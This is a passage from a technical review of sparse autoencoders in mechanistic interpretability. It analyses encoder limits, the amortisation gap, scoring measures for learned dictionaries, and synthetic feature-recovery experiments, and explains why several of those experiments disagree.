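Cui and colleagues propose lower weights for coordinates that mix many features, which reduces the interference terms in FᵀΓ²F. Weights can't remove the whole difference, though. In the running example, the codes can change in 192 independent directions without changing the sample, so no weighting of the coordinates can reveal errors in those directions.

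On synthetic data, the weighted autoencoder reconstructed the true codes better when they were dense, with about the same reconstruction error on the inputs. Cui and colleagues also trained top-k autoencoders with 32 active units on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They scored each unit by having one language model summarise the inputs that activate it most and another use the summary to predict which other inputs would activate it. Weighting raised the score in all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points (3.8 on average), though a milder weighting slightly lowered it in two layers. The score measures how easily a unit can be described. A unit that merges two features that usually occur together might also score well, so the improvement is weak evidence that the units match true features.

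### Units that get stuck

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the encoder and decoder differ. Their framework also covers transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from another's, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers or models at once.

They first show that an encoder equal to Fᵀ and a decoder equal to F give an error of order ε², where ε bounds the cosines between features. The bound doesn't show how the error grows with the number of features. In the running example, this encoder would activate about half of the 256 units on every sample, and the reconstruction error would be several times the squared length of the sample, which is worse than always predicting zero.

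Tang and colleagues prove that, under extreme sparsity, the leading part of the loss is zero if and only if the network reproduces each feature's direction when that feature is active alone. The copying network also satisfies this condition, so a network can satisfy it even if its units do not correspond to features.

Their account of local minima is more useful, because it describes a failure that can occur even when the objective favours the true dictionary. Suppose there are two features and two units, and only the more active unit fires. If unit 1 responds more strongly to both features, unit 2 never fires and receives no gradient. The decoder column of unit 1 then settles on a weighted average of the two feature directions, with weights that depend on how common and how strong each feature is, and on how strongly unit 1 responds to it. If two perpendicular features are equal in all these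 respects, the column has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the network loses half of the squared length of every sample.

Small changes to the weights do not make unit 2 fire, so this is a local minimum. Tang and colleagues prove that such minima exist in general when one unit responds to several features, which they call feature absorption. The cause differs from that of the merging in the L1 calculation, where the merged column lowers the objective. Here the merged column raises the objective, and the network stays at the minimum because the unused unit gets no gradient. Neuron resampling, a common practice that restarts unused units with new weights, can therefore free the network from this minimum, but it would not undo a merge caused by the L1 penalty.

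## What a one-layer encoder can decode

Even when no unit is stuck, a sparse autoencoder has to compute each code in a single pass, with one linear map and one threshold, while AMP and L1 solvers use the sample repeatedly. The single pass limits the accuracy of the codes, and it also affects the dictionary because training fits the decoder to those codes.

### One pass with the true dictionary

Suppose the encoder already has the true dictionary and uses its directions as weights, with a bias of −θ on every unit:

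$$z = \max(F^\top y - \theta,\;0).$$

When the dictionary's columns have length 1, the encoder performs the first pass of approximate message passing (AMP) with a soft threshold. It stops before the second pass, in which AMP would subtract the features it has found, so its estimate of each feature still includes interference from the other active features.

In the running example, with about 8 active features, this interference has a variance of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.54, as calculated earlier. We set the threshold at 1, the smallest strength an active feature can have, and treat the interference as Gaussian. Each inactive feature then has a 3.2 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, so the roughly 248 inactive features produce about 8 false activations. An active feature with a strength near 1 falls below the threshold half of the time, and one with a strength near 2 does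 so about 3 per cent of the time. Averaged over all strengths, the encoder misses about a fifth of the active features, so the code contains about 6 true activations and 8 false ones.

The Gaussian approximation is good for random directions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, show that if the dictionary's entries are Gaussian, the readings of inactive features are exactly Gaussian for any given sample, with a variance equal to the sample's squared length divided by M. Their features all have strength 1, but this result holds for other strengths too, as long as the inactive directions are independent of the sample. The standard deviation varies between samples, from about 0.33 with 3 active features to 0.69 with 13. The approximation also averages over dictionaries. In one fixed dictionary, two features may have a cosine of 0.5, and then either one, when active with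 strength 2, raises the other's reading to the threshold by itself.

Increasing the sample's magnitude doesn't help either, because signal and interference grow by the same factor (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026).

### Better thresholds and better directions

Raising the threshold reduces false activations but increases misses. Total errors are lowest at a threshold of about 1.45, where the encoder misses almost half of the active features. A top-k encoder with k = 8 adapts its threshold to each sample, but the readings are just as noisy, so it picks about 5 of the 8 features correctly.

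A trained encoder can use directions other than the dictionary's own. The best weights for reading feature i still respond fully to that feature, but are smaller along the directions in which the other features vary most. For random dictionaries, this lowers the interference variance from (N/M) to (N/M − 1) times the mean square strength of a feature, counting zeros. In the running example, it falls from 0.29 to 0.22.

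| Decoder with the true dictionary | True activations (of 8) | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Threshold 1.45 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Eight largest readings | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Threshold 1, best reading directions | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Iterative L1, predicted for large systems | 8 | 0 |

A network could also reduce interference by spreading its feature directions as evenly as possible. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same Gaussian approximation with the smallest mean squared cosine that 256 directions in 64 dimensions can have. Its formula also gives a variance of 0.22 here. Neither change would help nearly as much as a second pass, because fixed weights cannot depend on which other features are active in a particular sample.

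### How many dimensions one threshold needs

Li and colleagues' result also shows how wide a layer has to be for a single threshold to find exactly the right features. Suppose k features of strength 1 are active. Readings then have a standard deviation of about √(k/M). The largest of the N − k inactive readings is typically √(2 ln(N − k)) standard deviations above 0, and the smallest active reading is √(2 ln k) standard deviations below 1. A threshold fits between them only if

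$$M > k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln(N-k)}\right)^2.$$

For N = k⁴, this is 18k ln k dimensions. Li and colleagues compare it with about 2k ln(N − k) for L1 decoding, which is 8k ln k. The L1 figure is higher than the earlier limit of 2k ln(N/M) because it applies to a positive penalty and requires exactly the right set of active units. Iterative decoding therefore reduces the required width by a factor of 2.25 here, but both widths grow as k ln k.

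Comparisons of linear and nonlinear decoding can make the gap look much larger. For 100 active features out of a million, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. Both figures leave out constant factors, and the second is for a linear map with no threshold after it. Shi and colleagues note that the bound behind the linear figure requires a small error on every possible sparse input and doesn't apply to decoders with further nonlinear steps. The formulas above give about 6,900 dimensions for a single threshold and 2,800 for L1. A typical layer of 4,096 units is between the two, so an iterative decoder could succeed there where a one-pass encoder fails.

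The formula is less reliable for the running example, which is smaller and has varying strengths. Under the Gaussian approximation, one pass would need about 200 dimensions, about three times as many as the example has, to get down to one error per sample on average.

### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference means training one function to produce codes for all samples, instead of solving a new problem for each one. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough to produce the best codes and training finds such an encoder.

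O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, cannot recover all the sparse codes that an ideal decoder can. They consider all N-dimensional codes with at most K nonzero entries, where K is at least 2, projected into M < N dimensions in a way that still allows an ideal decoder to recover them.

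The proof needs only samples with one or two active features. Suppose the encoder is always right. When feature 1 is active alone, unit 1 outputs its strength. When features 1 and 2 are active together, unit 1 has to output the same number, but its input now also includes its response to feature 2. Because the map is linear, that response must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so each unit responds to exactly one feature. The N × N matrix of responses is therefore diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, so it has rank N. But the responses pass through M dimensions, so their rank is at most M, which contradicts M < N.

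The theorem sets a strict standard, because the encoder must get every strength exactly right in every possible sparse code. It doesn't give the size of the gap or cover encoders with several layers or passes. It is consistent with earlier results in which an encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right features in most random samples.

A related result concerns the probability that a feature is active. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, consider features that are either on or off, with Gaussian noise. They prove that no function of a single projection of the sample gives the exact probability if the feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's. With two features, the log-odds for feature 1 change along the direction

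$$f_1 + \big(p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}\big)f_2,$$

where p_on and p_off are the probabilities that feature 2 is active if feature 1 is on or off. When the sample leaves no doubt about feature 2, the two probabilities are equal and only f₁ matters. When feature 2 is in doubt, evidence about it also counts, so the best direction to read changes from sample to sample. The theorem covers ReLU encoders and several variants, but not top-k encoders, in which a unit's output depends on all the other readings.

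These two results concern the codes rather than the directions. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering the pattern of inputs on which it is active, and finds that neither implies the other in general. They coincide under special conditions, for example when samples that activate a unit mostly contain a single feature. The paper attributes several failures to the sparse reconstruction objective itself. An encoder with one ReLU per unit has a further limit, and how severe it is depends on how well a linear map and a ReLU can approximate the ideal rule for when the unit should be active. In the running example, a threshold of 1 approximates that rule badly, since more than half of the activations are false.

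### A poor dictionary or a poor encoder?

When an SAE's codes are wrong, the error may come from the dictionary or the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues test them separately on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active per sample. They score codes with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs learned units with true features and averages the correlations, so a perfect match scores 1.

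- With the true codes as training targets, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scores about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
- With the true dictionary fixed, networks with a hidden layer score nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising each code separately from the SAE's output does best.
- With both unknown, sparse coding, which optimises a code for every sample during training, predicts the codes more than 10 per cent better than the SAE.

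So the encoder falls short even when the dictionary is correct. This small problem is hard for any L1 method because its density of 0.19 is almost at the L1 limit for signed codes at α = 0.5. But the gap between the SAE encoder and the deeper networks was slightly wider in a larger test with known codes, which had 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The density there is only 0.02, so the difficulty of the decoding problem does not explain the gap.

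The comparison may overstate the advantage of sparse coding. The strengths come from a Gaussian with mean zero, and a ReLU unit cannot output the negative ones. In the small problem, even a unit that copied every positive strength exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its feature. Sparse coding without a sign constraint does not have this limit.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude instead that the main problem is the learned dictionary, whose columns point in substantially wrong directions. They keep the decoder of a trained SAE and replace its encoder with FISTA, a fast iterative solver for the L1 problem. The codes barely improve, whether the solver starts from zero or from the SAE's own code. With the true dictionary, the same solver recovers the codes almost perfectly in problems with up to 10,000 features.

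The two findings are compatible. O'Neill and colleagues show that one encoder pass is not enough even with a good dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that better decoding cannot make up for a bad dictionary. Because the SAE learned its dictionary with a one-pass encoder, replacing the encoder after training doesn't show why the dictionary was bad.

### How wrong codes distort the dictionary

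Suppose two features have directions f₁ and f₂ with a cosine of 0.5, and the encoder uses these true directions with a threshold of 0.5. If a sample contains only feature 2 with strength 2, the readings are 1 and 2, so the codes are 0.5 and 1.5 and the reconstruction is 0.5f₁ + 1.5f₂. The residual is 0.5(f₂ − f₁). Gradient descent adds this residual to each active unit's column in proportion to its code, so it tilts column 1 towards f₂ and column 2 away from f₁, even though both columns were correct before the update. An iterative decoder would have left unit 1 inactive, so column 1 would not have moved.

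With only two features, the encoder could learn to detect feature 1 with weights perpendicular to f₂. In the running example, a unit's weights can be perpendicular to at most 63 of the other 255 features, so some false activations remain.

One-pass decoding can even make a wrong dictionary the better solution. Plascencia trains with half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the codes, and λ is at most 0.01. At that value, the running example gives approximately these costs per sample:

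| Solution | Cost per sample |
|---|---|
| True dictionary with exact codes | 0.12 |
| Network that copies its input with 128 units | 0.28 |
| True dictionary read once, soft threshold | above 2 |

The last figure comes from state evolution with the threshold used earlier, 1.35 standard deviations of the interference. The squared error is about 4, nearly a quarter of the sample's squared length. Better encoder weights would reduce the loss, but it would have to fall about eightfold to match copying. So the objective favours the true dictionary over copying when decoding is exact, but not when this encoder does the decoding. Plascencia's trained networks reconstruct almost perfectly with codes 10 to 28 times too dense, but Plascencia leaves open whether amortisation is the cause.

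Experiments that change the encoder during training support this mechanism. In the small problem of O'Neill and colleagues, sparse coding and networks with a hidden layer learned dictionaries that scored about 10 per cent higher than the SAE's. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 active at once. The score for dictionary learning with FISTA rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples, but the SAEs did not close the gap with more data. Those 1,000 samples amount to 10 per feature, about five times the roughly 2 per feature at which the replica equations predict that learning can start for Gaussian strengths.

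Iterative decoding can still produce a poor dictionary. With 5,000 features, the columns learned with FISTA had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the codes were about as poor as the SAEs'. Good decoding depends on a good dictionary, as in message passing, so training can stall.

### Encoders that take several steps

A matching-pursuit encoder finds features one at a time. It picks the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the sample, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on the residual. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) unrolls a fixed number of these steps into an SAE's encoder.

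In the running example, the first choice is usually right, because with the true directions the largest active reading is typically about 2.4 and the largest inactive one about 1.5. Subtracting the chosen feature's contribution removes 2.4² ≈ 5.8 of the sample's squared length of 18.7, so the interference variance for the next choice falls by about 30 per cent. The first estimated strength is often too high, since the largest reading tends to include interference that raised it. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the chosen strengths after each step.

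Each step of matching pursuit leaves a residual perpendicular to the direction just chosen. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this property to explain why a matching-pursuit SAE's reconstruction error keeps falling with more steps, whereas the error of ReLU SAEs levels off. However, matching-pursuit encoders can overfit on realistic data.

Another option is to unroll an L1 solver. Each layer performs one step of iterative thresholding, and training adjusts its weights so that a few layers achieve what would otherwise take many. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) compares such an encoder with two iterative solvers and a hybrid, using the same architecture and sparsity penalty throughout. The learned dictionaries still differ because the codes differ.

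How much time the extra steps take depends on the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries whose columns have only a few nonzero entries. With 7 entries per column, a trained top-k encoder and a one-shot version of orthogonal matching pursuit agree on about 82 per cent of the active units. Refitting the strengths of the chosen units, without changing which units are chosen, lowers the relative error by 0.024 and makes encoding 2.6 times slower. With a dense dictionary, the pursuit has to run step by step, and encoding is about 11,000 times slower.

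Language models have no true dictionary to compare with, so researchers use indirect measures. O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders on 406 million tokens at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 units. The iterative encoder ran 100 steps per batch.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active units per token | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
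| One hidden layer of 8,448 units | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The description score is an F1 score from the same kind of automated description test that Cui and colleagues used. The hidden layer gives lower error with fewer active units. O'Neill and colleagues say they did not optimise the iterative method for this scale, so its result is a weak test of iteration.

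Vafaii and colleagues tested their own iterative method on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In it, active units suppress others with overlapping directions, and the decoder update compensates for rare features. With about 524,000 units, the method scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of a concept without disturbing the others, compared with 0.748 for the best one-pass SAE they trained on the same amount of data. An iterative baseline with ordinary decoder training scored 0.685, so iteration alone does not explain the improvement. On synthetic data, removing the suppression between units reduced dictionary recovery more when feature directions overlapped more, as the interference calculation would suggest.

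## What sparse autoencoders recover when features are independent

Experiments with planted dictionaries show how much the limits of the objective and the encoder matter in practice. SAEs recover every planted feature in some experiments, but in others they recover almost none while reconstructing the data nearly perfectly. The results differ partly because researchers score dictionaries in different ways.

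### Scoring a learned dictionary

Let f_i be the true directions and d_j the learned columns, all of length 1. The average best cosine that researchers at Conjecture used is called the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; f_i\cdot d_j.$$

Very different dictionaries can have the same MMCS. Suppose that 90 per cent of the features in the running example have an exact match, and the best match for each of the rest has a cosine of only 0.35, as it would with random columns. The MMCS is then about 0.935. It is also 0.935 if every feature's best match has a cosine of 0.935, but then no feature reaches the 0.95 that Plascencia requires for a match. MMCS also leaves out columns that are not the best match for any feature, so a large dictionary can contain many meaningless columns and still score close to 1.

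The matched-feature fraction uses a cut-off instead of an average, and it requires a separate column for each feature. Plascencia computes it with an algorithm that finds the largest possible set of feature–column pairs. Requiring separate columns makes no difference in the running example, because a column can be within 18 degrees of two features only if those features are within 36 degrees of each other. That means a cosine of at least 0.8, and the largest cosine between two true features is typically about 0.5. The weakness of this measure is its cut-off, because a cosine of 0.94 counts for as little as one of 0.35. It therefore helps to also know the median best cosine and the number of features above a lower bar, such as 0.90.

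Chance also affects these scores, especially in low dimensions. In 64 dimensions, a random column practically never reaches a cosine of 0.90 with a given feature. In 8 dimensions, if matches of either sign count, 128 random columns would match about 11 per cent of features at 0.90, and the median best cosine would be 0.83.

Neither measure involves the codes, which researchers evaluate using the correlation between units and features, the F1 score, or the density of the code. Density is the easiest to compute, but it measures only how many units are active, not whether they are the right ones. It also depends on the threshold for counting a unit as active. Plascencia uses 10⁻⁸, so an activation far too small to affect the reconstruction counts as much as a large one.

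### The 2022 experiment

Lee Sharkey and others at Conjecture tested whether a simple SAE would find the true features or merely some dictionary with a low loss. They drew feature directions at random, with twice as many features as dimensions, and combined a few of them in each sample with random positive strengths. To resemble neural data, they made some features more common than others and correlated their activity, so the features were not independent. They used a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.

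With as many units as true features, the SAE recovered the dictionary well for penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. At lower penalties it reconstructed the samples well but recovered the features poorly, and at higher penalties too few units were active. With the penalty fixed at 0.1, recovery was almost complete with between one and eight times as many units as features, and declined slowly beyond that. Larger dictionaries worked better with larger penalties, so the two settings have to be tuned together.

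The researchers also looked for signs of good recovery that do not require the true dictionary. Units that never fire began to appear once the penalty or the dictionary became too large. Near the best penalty, both parts of the loss barely changed as the penalty increased. They also proposed checking whether dictionaries of different sizes match, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. This reasoning fails if the objective favours a particular wrong dictionary, as the L1 objective does when one feature fires only with another. Separately trained SAEs could then learn the same merged column.

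The Conjecture post calls its results preliminary, but for several years they were a good reason to expect L1-penalised SAEs to recover planted features, at least at some penalty strength.

### Training on the running example

In September 2026, Plascencia reported much worse results for the running example. The open problem behind the experiment specifies a grid of 165 settings, which combine eleven nesting fractions, five penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01, and dictionary sizes of 128, 256 and 512 units. The nesting fraction is the share of feature pairs in which one feature can fire only when the other does, so features are independent when it is zero.

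The SAE is again a ReLU network with an L1 penalty, without an output offset. Each run starts from a random decoder, with the encoder set to its transpose, and makes 200,000 updates with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Every update uses the exact gradient over all 262,144 training samples, which is slow and rarely done in practice. Twenty runs with 256 units took 10.2 hours on one graphics card. Plascencia therefore ran only 10 of the 165 settings this way, with 20 random starts each, and scored the trained SAEs on 65,536 fresh samples.

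Only one of the ten settings has independent features, and it uses 256 units and the largest penalty. None of its 20 runs matched any feature, and no feature had a column at a cosine of 0.90 or more. The median best cosine was 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. On average 123 units were active per sample, compared with 8 true features. With no successes in 20 runs, the chance of full recovery at this setting is probably below 14 per cent, but it may not be zero.

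The results on the penalty and dictionary size come from settings where half of the pairs are nested. At a penalty of 0.01, these runs are almost indistinguishable from runs with independent features, so they are a reasonable guide to the independent case.

| Nested pairs | Units | Penalty λ | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or above (of 256) | Matched fraction | Active units per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
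| none | 256 | 0.01 | 0.580 | 0 | 0 | 123 |
| half | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0 | 80 |
| half | 256 | 0.0003 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.001 | 75 |
| half | 256 | 0.001 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.001 | 78 |
| half | 256 | 0.003 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 0.005 | 115 |
| half | 256 | 0.01 | 0.584 | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| half | 512 | 0.001 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 0.036 | 120 |

None of the 200 runs recovered the whole dictionary. In 44 of them, at least one feature had a match. There were 215 matches in total, about 185 of them from the setting with 512 units. The runs still reconstructed fresh samples very well, with an average squared error of at most about a thousandth of a sample's squared length. Plascencia calls this combination of good reconstruction, dense codes and poorly aligned columns the diffuse phase.

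With independent features, the learned codes were 15 times denser than the true ones. Across all ten settings the ratio ranged from 10 to 28, and it was highest when all pairs were nested, which makes the true codes sparser. In every setting in the table, more units are active than the 64 dimensions of a sample. Codes that dense can reproduce any sample from almost any dictionary, so the low reconstruction error is not evidence that the true columns were recovered.

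At the largest penalty, the average unit fires on 48 per cent of samples. A unit with no effective threshold fires on about half, so the network may be nearly copying its input, with the signal spread over many directions, instead of detecting features. Plascencia similarly describes the solution as a dense, well-spread set of directions that the penalty turns only slowly towards the true ones.

Alignment improves as the penalty rises to 0.003, then drops at 0.01, where activations also shrink. Plascencia notes that this pattern fits the known shrinkage effect of L1 penalties but does not claim that shrinkage causes the drop. Simple shrinkage seems too small to explain it, because with this objective a penalty of 0.01 lowers the activation for an isolated feature by 0.01, which is at most 1 per cent of the feature's strength.

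Doubling the number of units raised the matched fraction from 0.001 to 0.036, more than any other change did. Each unit fired on 23 per cent of samples instead of 30 per cent, but because there were twice as many units, the number active per sample rose from 78 to 120. In 5 of the 20 runs with 512 units, at least two columns matched the same feature.

### Longer training and smaller batches

Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations on the setting with the best median cosine, which had 256 units, a penalty of 0.003 and half of the pairs nested. One was that training had been too short. Doubling the updates to 400,000 moved the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729 and left the matched fraction at about 0.004.

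Training on the exact gradient might also have caused the poor recovery. In practice, people train SAEs on small random batches, and the noise this adds could help the network leave a poor solution. With batches of 4,096 samples, the median cosine reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and stayed there. On average, only 0.25 features per run had a cosine above 0.95. The 20 runs took under ten minutes instead of ten hours.

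That speed made it possible to train the whole grid with small batches, which added 3,300 runs. None recovered the full dictionary. A third of them could not have, because 128 units cannot provide separate columns for 256 features. The rest include 200 runs with independent features, covering all five penalties and both larger dictionary sizes. The best setting in the entire grid was in this group. It used 512 units and a penalty of 0.001, and its runs matched an average of 4.6 per cent of the features, or about 12 of 256.

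These checks show that the failure does not depend on exact gradients or on stopping early. Optimisation could still be the cause, because both kinds of run use Adam with the same learning rate and start from random directions.

### Comparison with the thresholds

The training set has 1,024 samples per feature, about 900 times the identifiability threshold of 1.14 and 250 times the algorithmic threshold for Gaussian strengths, yet the best runs matched fewer than one in twenty features. The thresholds are uncertain, but not by enough to explain this failure.

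The low error on fresh samples shows that the SAE has not memorised its training set, which is further evidence that a lack of data is not the problem. An SAE with 256 units has about 33,000 parameters, and the training set contains 16.8 million numbers. More samples would therefore hardly change the objective that training minimises.

Plascencia did not vary the number of samples, so the experiment cannot show whether SAEs have their own sample threshold. All runs used the same randomly drawn dictionary, and the 20 runs at each setting also shared their training data, so those 20 differ only in their starting point. A second dictionary might give somewhat different numbers, though random directions in 64 dimensions are so similar statistically that a reversal of the results would be surprising. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Plascencia has released the code, the seeds and some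 of the trained networks, so the results are easy to check.

### Objective, encoder or optimisation

If the data are sufficient, the failure must come from the objective, the encoder or the training process. With exact codes, the objective is lower for the true dictionary than for copying the input, so minimising it would not lead to copying.

A theorem by Peng and colleagues supports this for exact counts of active features. Suppose at most K true features are active at once and the inputs cover the combinations of features richly enough. Then any other dictionary that explains the data needs at least 2K active features on some inputs, unless a further dictionary is both smaller and sparser than it. The diffuse solutions are consistent with this, because they use far more active units than the true dictionary does. The theorem does not cover the L1 norm or trained encoders, but it makes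 it unlikely that the SAEs are finding an equally sparse alternative dictionary in the running example.

The picture changes when an encoder with the true dictionary has to compute the codes in a single pass, because its squared error of about 4 costs 2 before any penalty. Its codes add up to about 12, and those of a copying network to about 28. The costs are therefore 2 + 12λ and 28λ, and they are equal at a penalty of roughly

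$$\lambda \approx \frac{2}{28-12} \approx 0.13.$$

Below this value, copying gives a lower loss. The largest penalty in the grid is 0.01, about one thirteenth of the break-even value. Better encoder weights would reduce the error and so lower the break-even point, and training can reach a solution between the two. Still, the estimate suggests that the encoder and the weak penalty together give a dense solution the lower loss at every setting in the grid.

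Alignment fell when the penalty rose from 0.003 to 0.01, which seems to count against this explanation. But the grid ends at 0.01, so penalties near 0.1 remain untested.

The evidence on optimisation is mixed. At each setting, the final losses from all 20 starts agreed to three decimal places. Runs stuck in unrelated poor minima would usually end at different losses, though the losses could also agree if many dense dictionaries were equally good. The loss was also still changing slightly at the end of training, typically by 0.07 per cent over the last 4,000 updates. If it kept falling at that rate, another 200,000 updates would lower it by about 3 per cent, whereas the true dictionary with exact codes has less than half the loss of copying.

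Starting an SAE at the true dictionary would separate these explanations. If training moved the columns away from the true ones and reached a lower loss, the objective with this encoder would be at fault. If the columns stayed in place and the loss was lower than that of the diffuse solutions, the random starts would have missed a better solution. Plascencia used only random starts and lists a comparison with exact codes among the next steps.

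### A small problem that SAEs solve

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found SAEs that recovered every feature represented in the activations of a much smaller problem. Bal trained a network to pass 32 features through 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature was active independently with probability 0.05 and had a strength between 0 and 1. The loss gave each successive feature slightly less weight, and the network represented 22 features, dropping the 10 least important. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 units on the 8-dimensional activations, three times for each setting. A represented feature counted as recovered if some column had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it in absolute value.

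| SAE | Active units per sample | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| Top-k, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

As in the running example, good reconstruction did not mean good recovery. The top-k SAE with 13 active units had a reconstruction error 34 times lower than the one with 4, but it recovered only as many features as random columns would. Eight suitable columns can reproduce any vector in 8 dimensions, so a limit of 13 hardly constrains the dictionary.

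The penalties in this experiment help interpret the failures on the running example. Bal uses the full squared error and features with an average strength of 0.5, while Plascencia uses half the squared error and an average strength of 1.5. Converting Bal's penalties to Plascencia's scale therefore means halving them and multiplying by three. The only L1 setting that worked well for Bal, 0.1, corresponds to about 0.15 on the running example, close to the estimated break-even point. The largest penalty in Plascencia's grid corresponds to about 0.007 in Bal's units, between the two settings where L1 recovered 15 and 23 per cent of features, not far above chance.

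### Columns that never fire for their feature

Bal also tested whether a recovered feature has a working unit by presenting the feature alone and checking whether the matched unit fires. The first intervention sets the unit to zero to measure how much the reconstruction of that feature drops compared with the others. The second switches the unit on when the feature is absent.

The top-k SAE that scored 22 of 22 had two matched units that never fired in 500 samples containing their feature. Retraining in a version of the program that gives repeatable results again produced two such units, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The small network had placed some features in opposite directions, so a column pointing along one also had a cosine of almost −1 with the other. Because the score uses absolute values, the column counted as a match for both, but its unit fired for only one. Strengths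 are never negative in this data, so a column pointing the wrong way has not recovered the feature. Unless other columns pointed the right way for those two features, 20 of 22 is a fairer score.

In the SAE with 13 active units, 17 of the 22 best matches (77 per cent) were units that never fired, but only one of those 17 passed the 0.90 bar. The experiment does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that up to 77 per cent of the features passing the bar had units that never fired.

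Retraining also raises doubts about how stable the scores are. With 13 active units, the retrained SAE recovered 18 of 22 features, compared with an average of 11 per cent (about 2 features) in the earlier runs. Bal regards the retraining as a robustness check that the main finding passed, and the retrained SAE did still have perfectly aligned units that never fire. But the jump from 2 features to 18 is far larger than the variation between the earlier runs, so the recovery score at this setting is not reliable. With 4 active units, the score was perfect both times.

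### Tests without a penalty

Two other synthetic tests study SAEs and related networks without an L1 penalty. In one, Cui and colleagues used 200 features in 20 dimensions, with feature directions learned by a small network. Units mixed fewer features as the true codes became sparser, which Cui and colleagues take as evidence that SAEs generally fail unless features are extremely sparse.

They varied the sparsity over its whole range, but part of that range is uninformative about SAEs. With 20 dimensions for 200 features, α is 0.1, so the counting bound rules out recovery by any method once more than a tenth of the features are active. Any features that the small network doesn't represent are lost as well. For random directions, L1 decoding with a known dictionary would work only up to about 2.4 per cent of features active, or roughly 5 features. So a good learner would also need sparse codes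 here, though not necessarily with only one feature active at a time. The score counts how many features activate a unit and does not measure the direction of its column, so it can't be compared with a matched-feature fraction.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Linear Representation Bench, a set of synthetic data with known features for testing SAEs and related methods. In its most striking example, the data have four feature directions, and the trained network reaches almost zero loss although its encoder and decoder directions match none of them. Training here reaches a solution like the copying solutions that the theory of SAEs without a penalty allows.

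As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which constrains some of the learned features to directions the analyst already knows. They report substantially better recovery on synthetic data. Like the noisy copy in blind calibration, anchors give the SAE information about the dictionary that it would otherwise have to learn from the samples, so better recovery with anchors does not show what an SAE can find without them. The theory behind the method also assumes at most one active feature per sample on average, while the running example has 8.

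### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Features and dimensions | Average active features | Units | Sparsity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | two features per dimension | few, correlated | 1 to 8 times the features | L1, λ = 0.1 | almost complete recovery by MMCS |
| Bal | 22 in 8 | 1.1 | 128 | top-k, k = 4 | 100% at 0.90, either sign |
| Bal | 22 in 8 | 1.1 | 128 | L1, λ = 0.1 | 77% at 0.90, either sign |
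| Cui and colleagues | 200 in 20 | varied | 200 | ReLU, no penalty | units mix fewer features when codes are sparser |
| Plascencia, exact gradient | 256 in 64 | 8 | 256 | L1, λ = 0.01 | 0% at 0.95 |
| Plascencia, small batches | 256 in 64 | 8 | 512 | L1, λ = 0.001 | 4.6% at 0.95 |

The stricter score explains little of the gap. Even with the threshold lowered from 0.95 to 0.90, the exact-gradient runs recover no features when the features are independent, and at most 34 of 256 in any other setting that Plascencia ran with exact gradients. Spare units are not essential, since the Conjecture SAEs worked with exactly as many units as features. They also worked with random directions, so the running example's random dictionary is not enough to explain the failure.

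Plascencia suggests that the lack of remedies for inactive units may also be a cause. Restarting inactive units would probably not help much here, because the average unit is active far too often.

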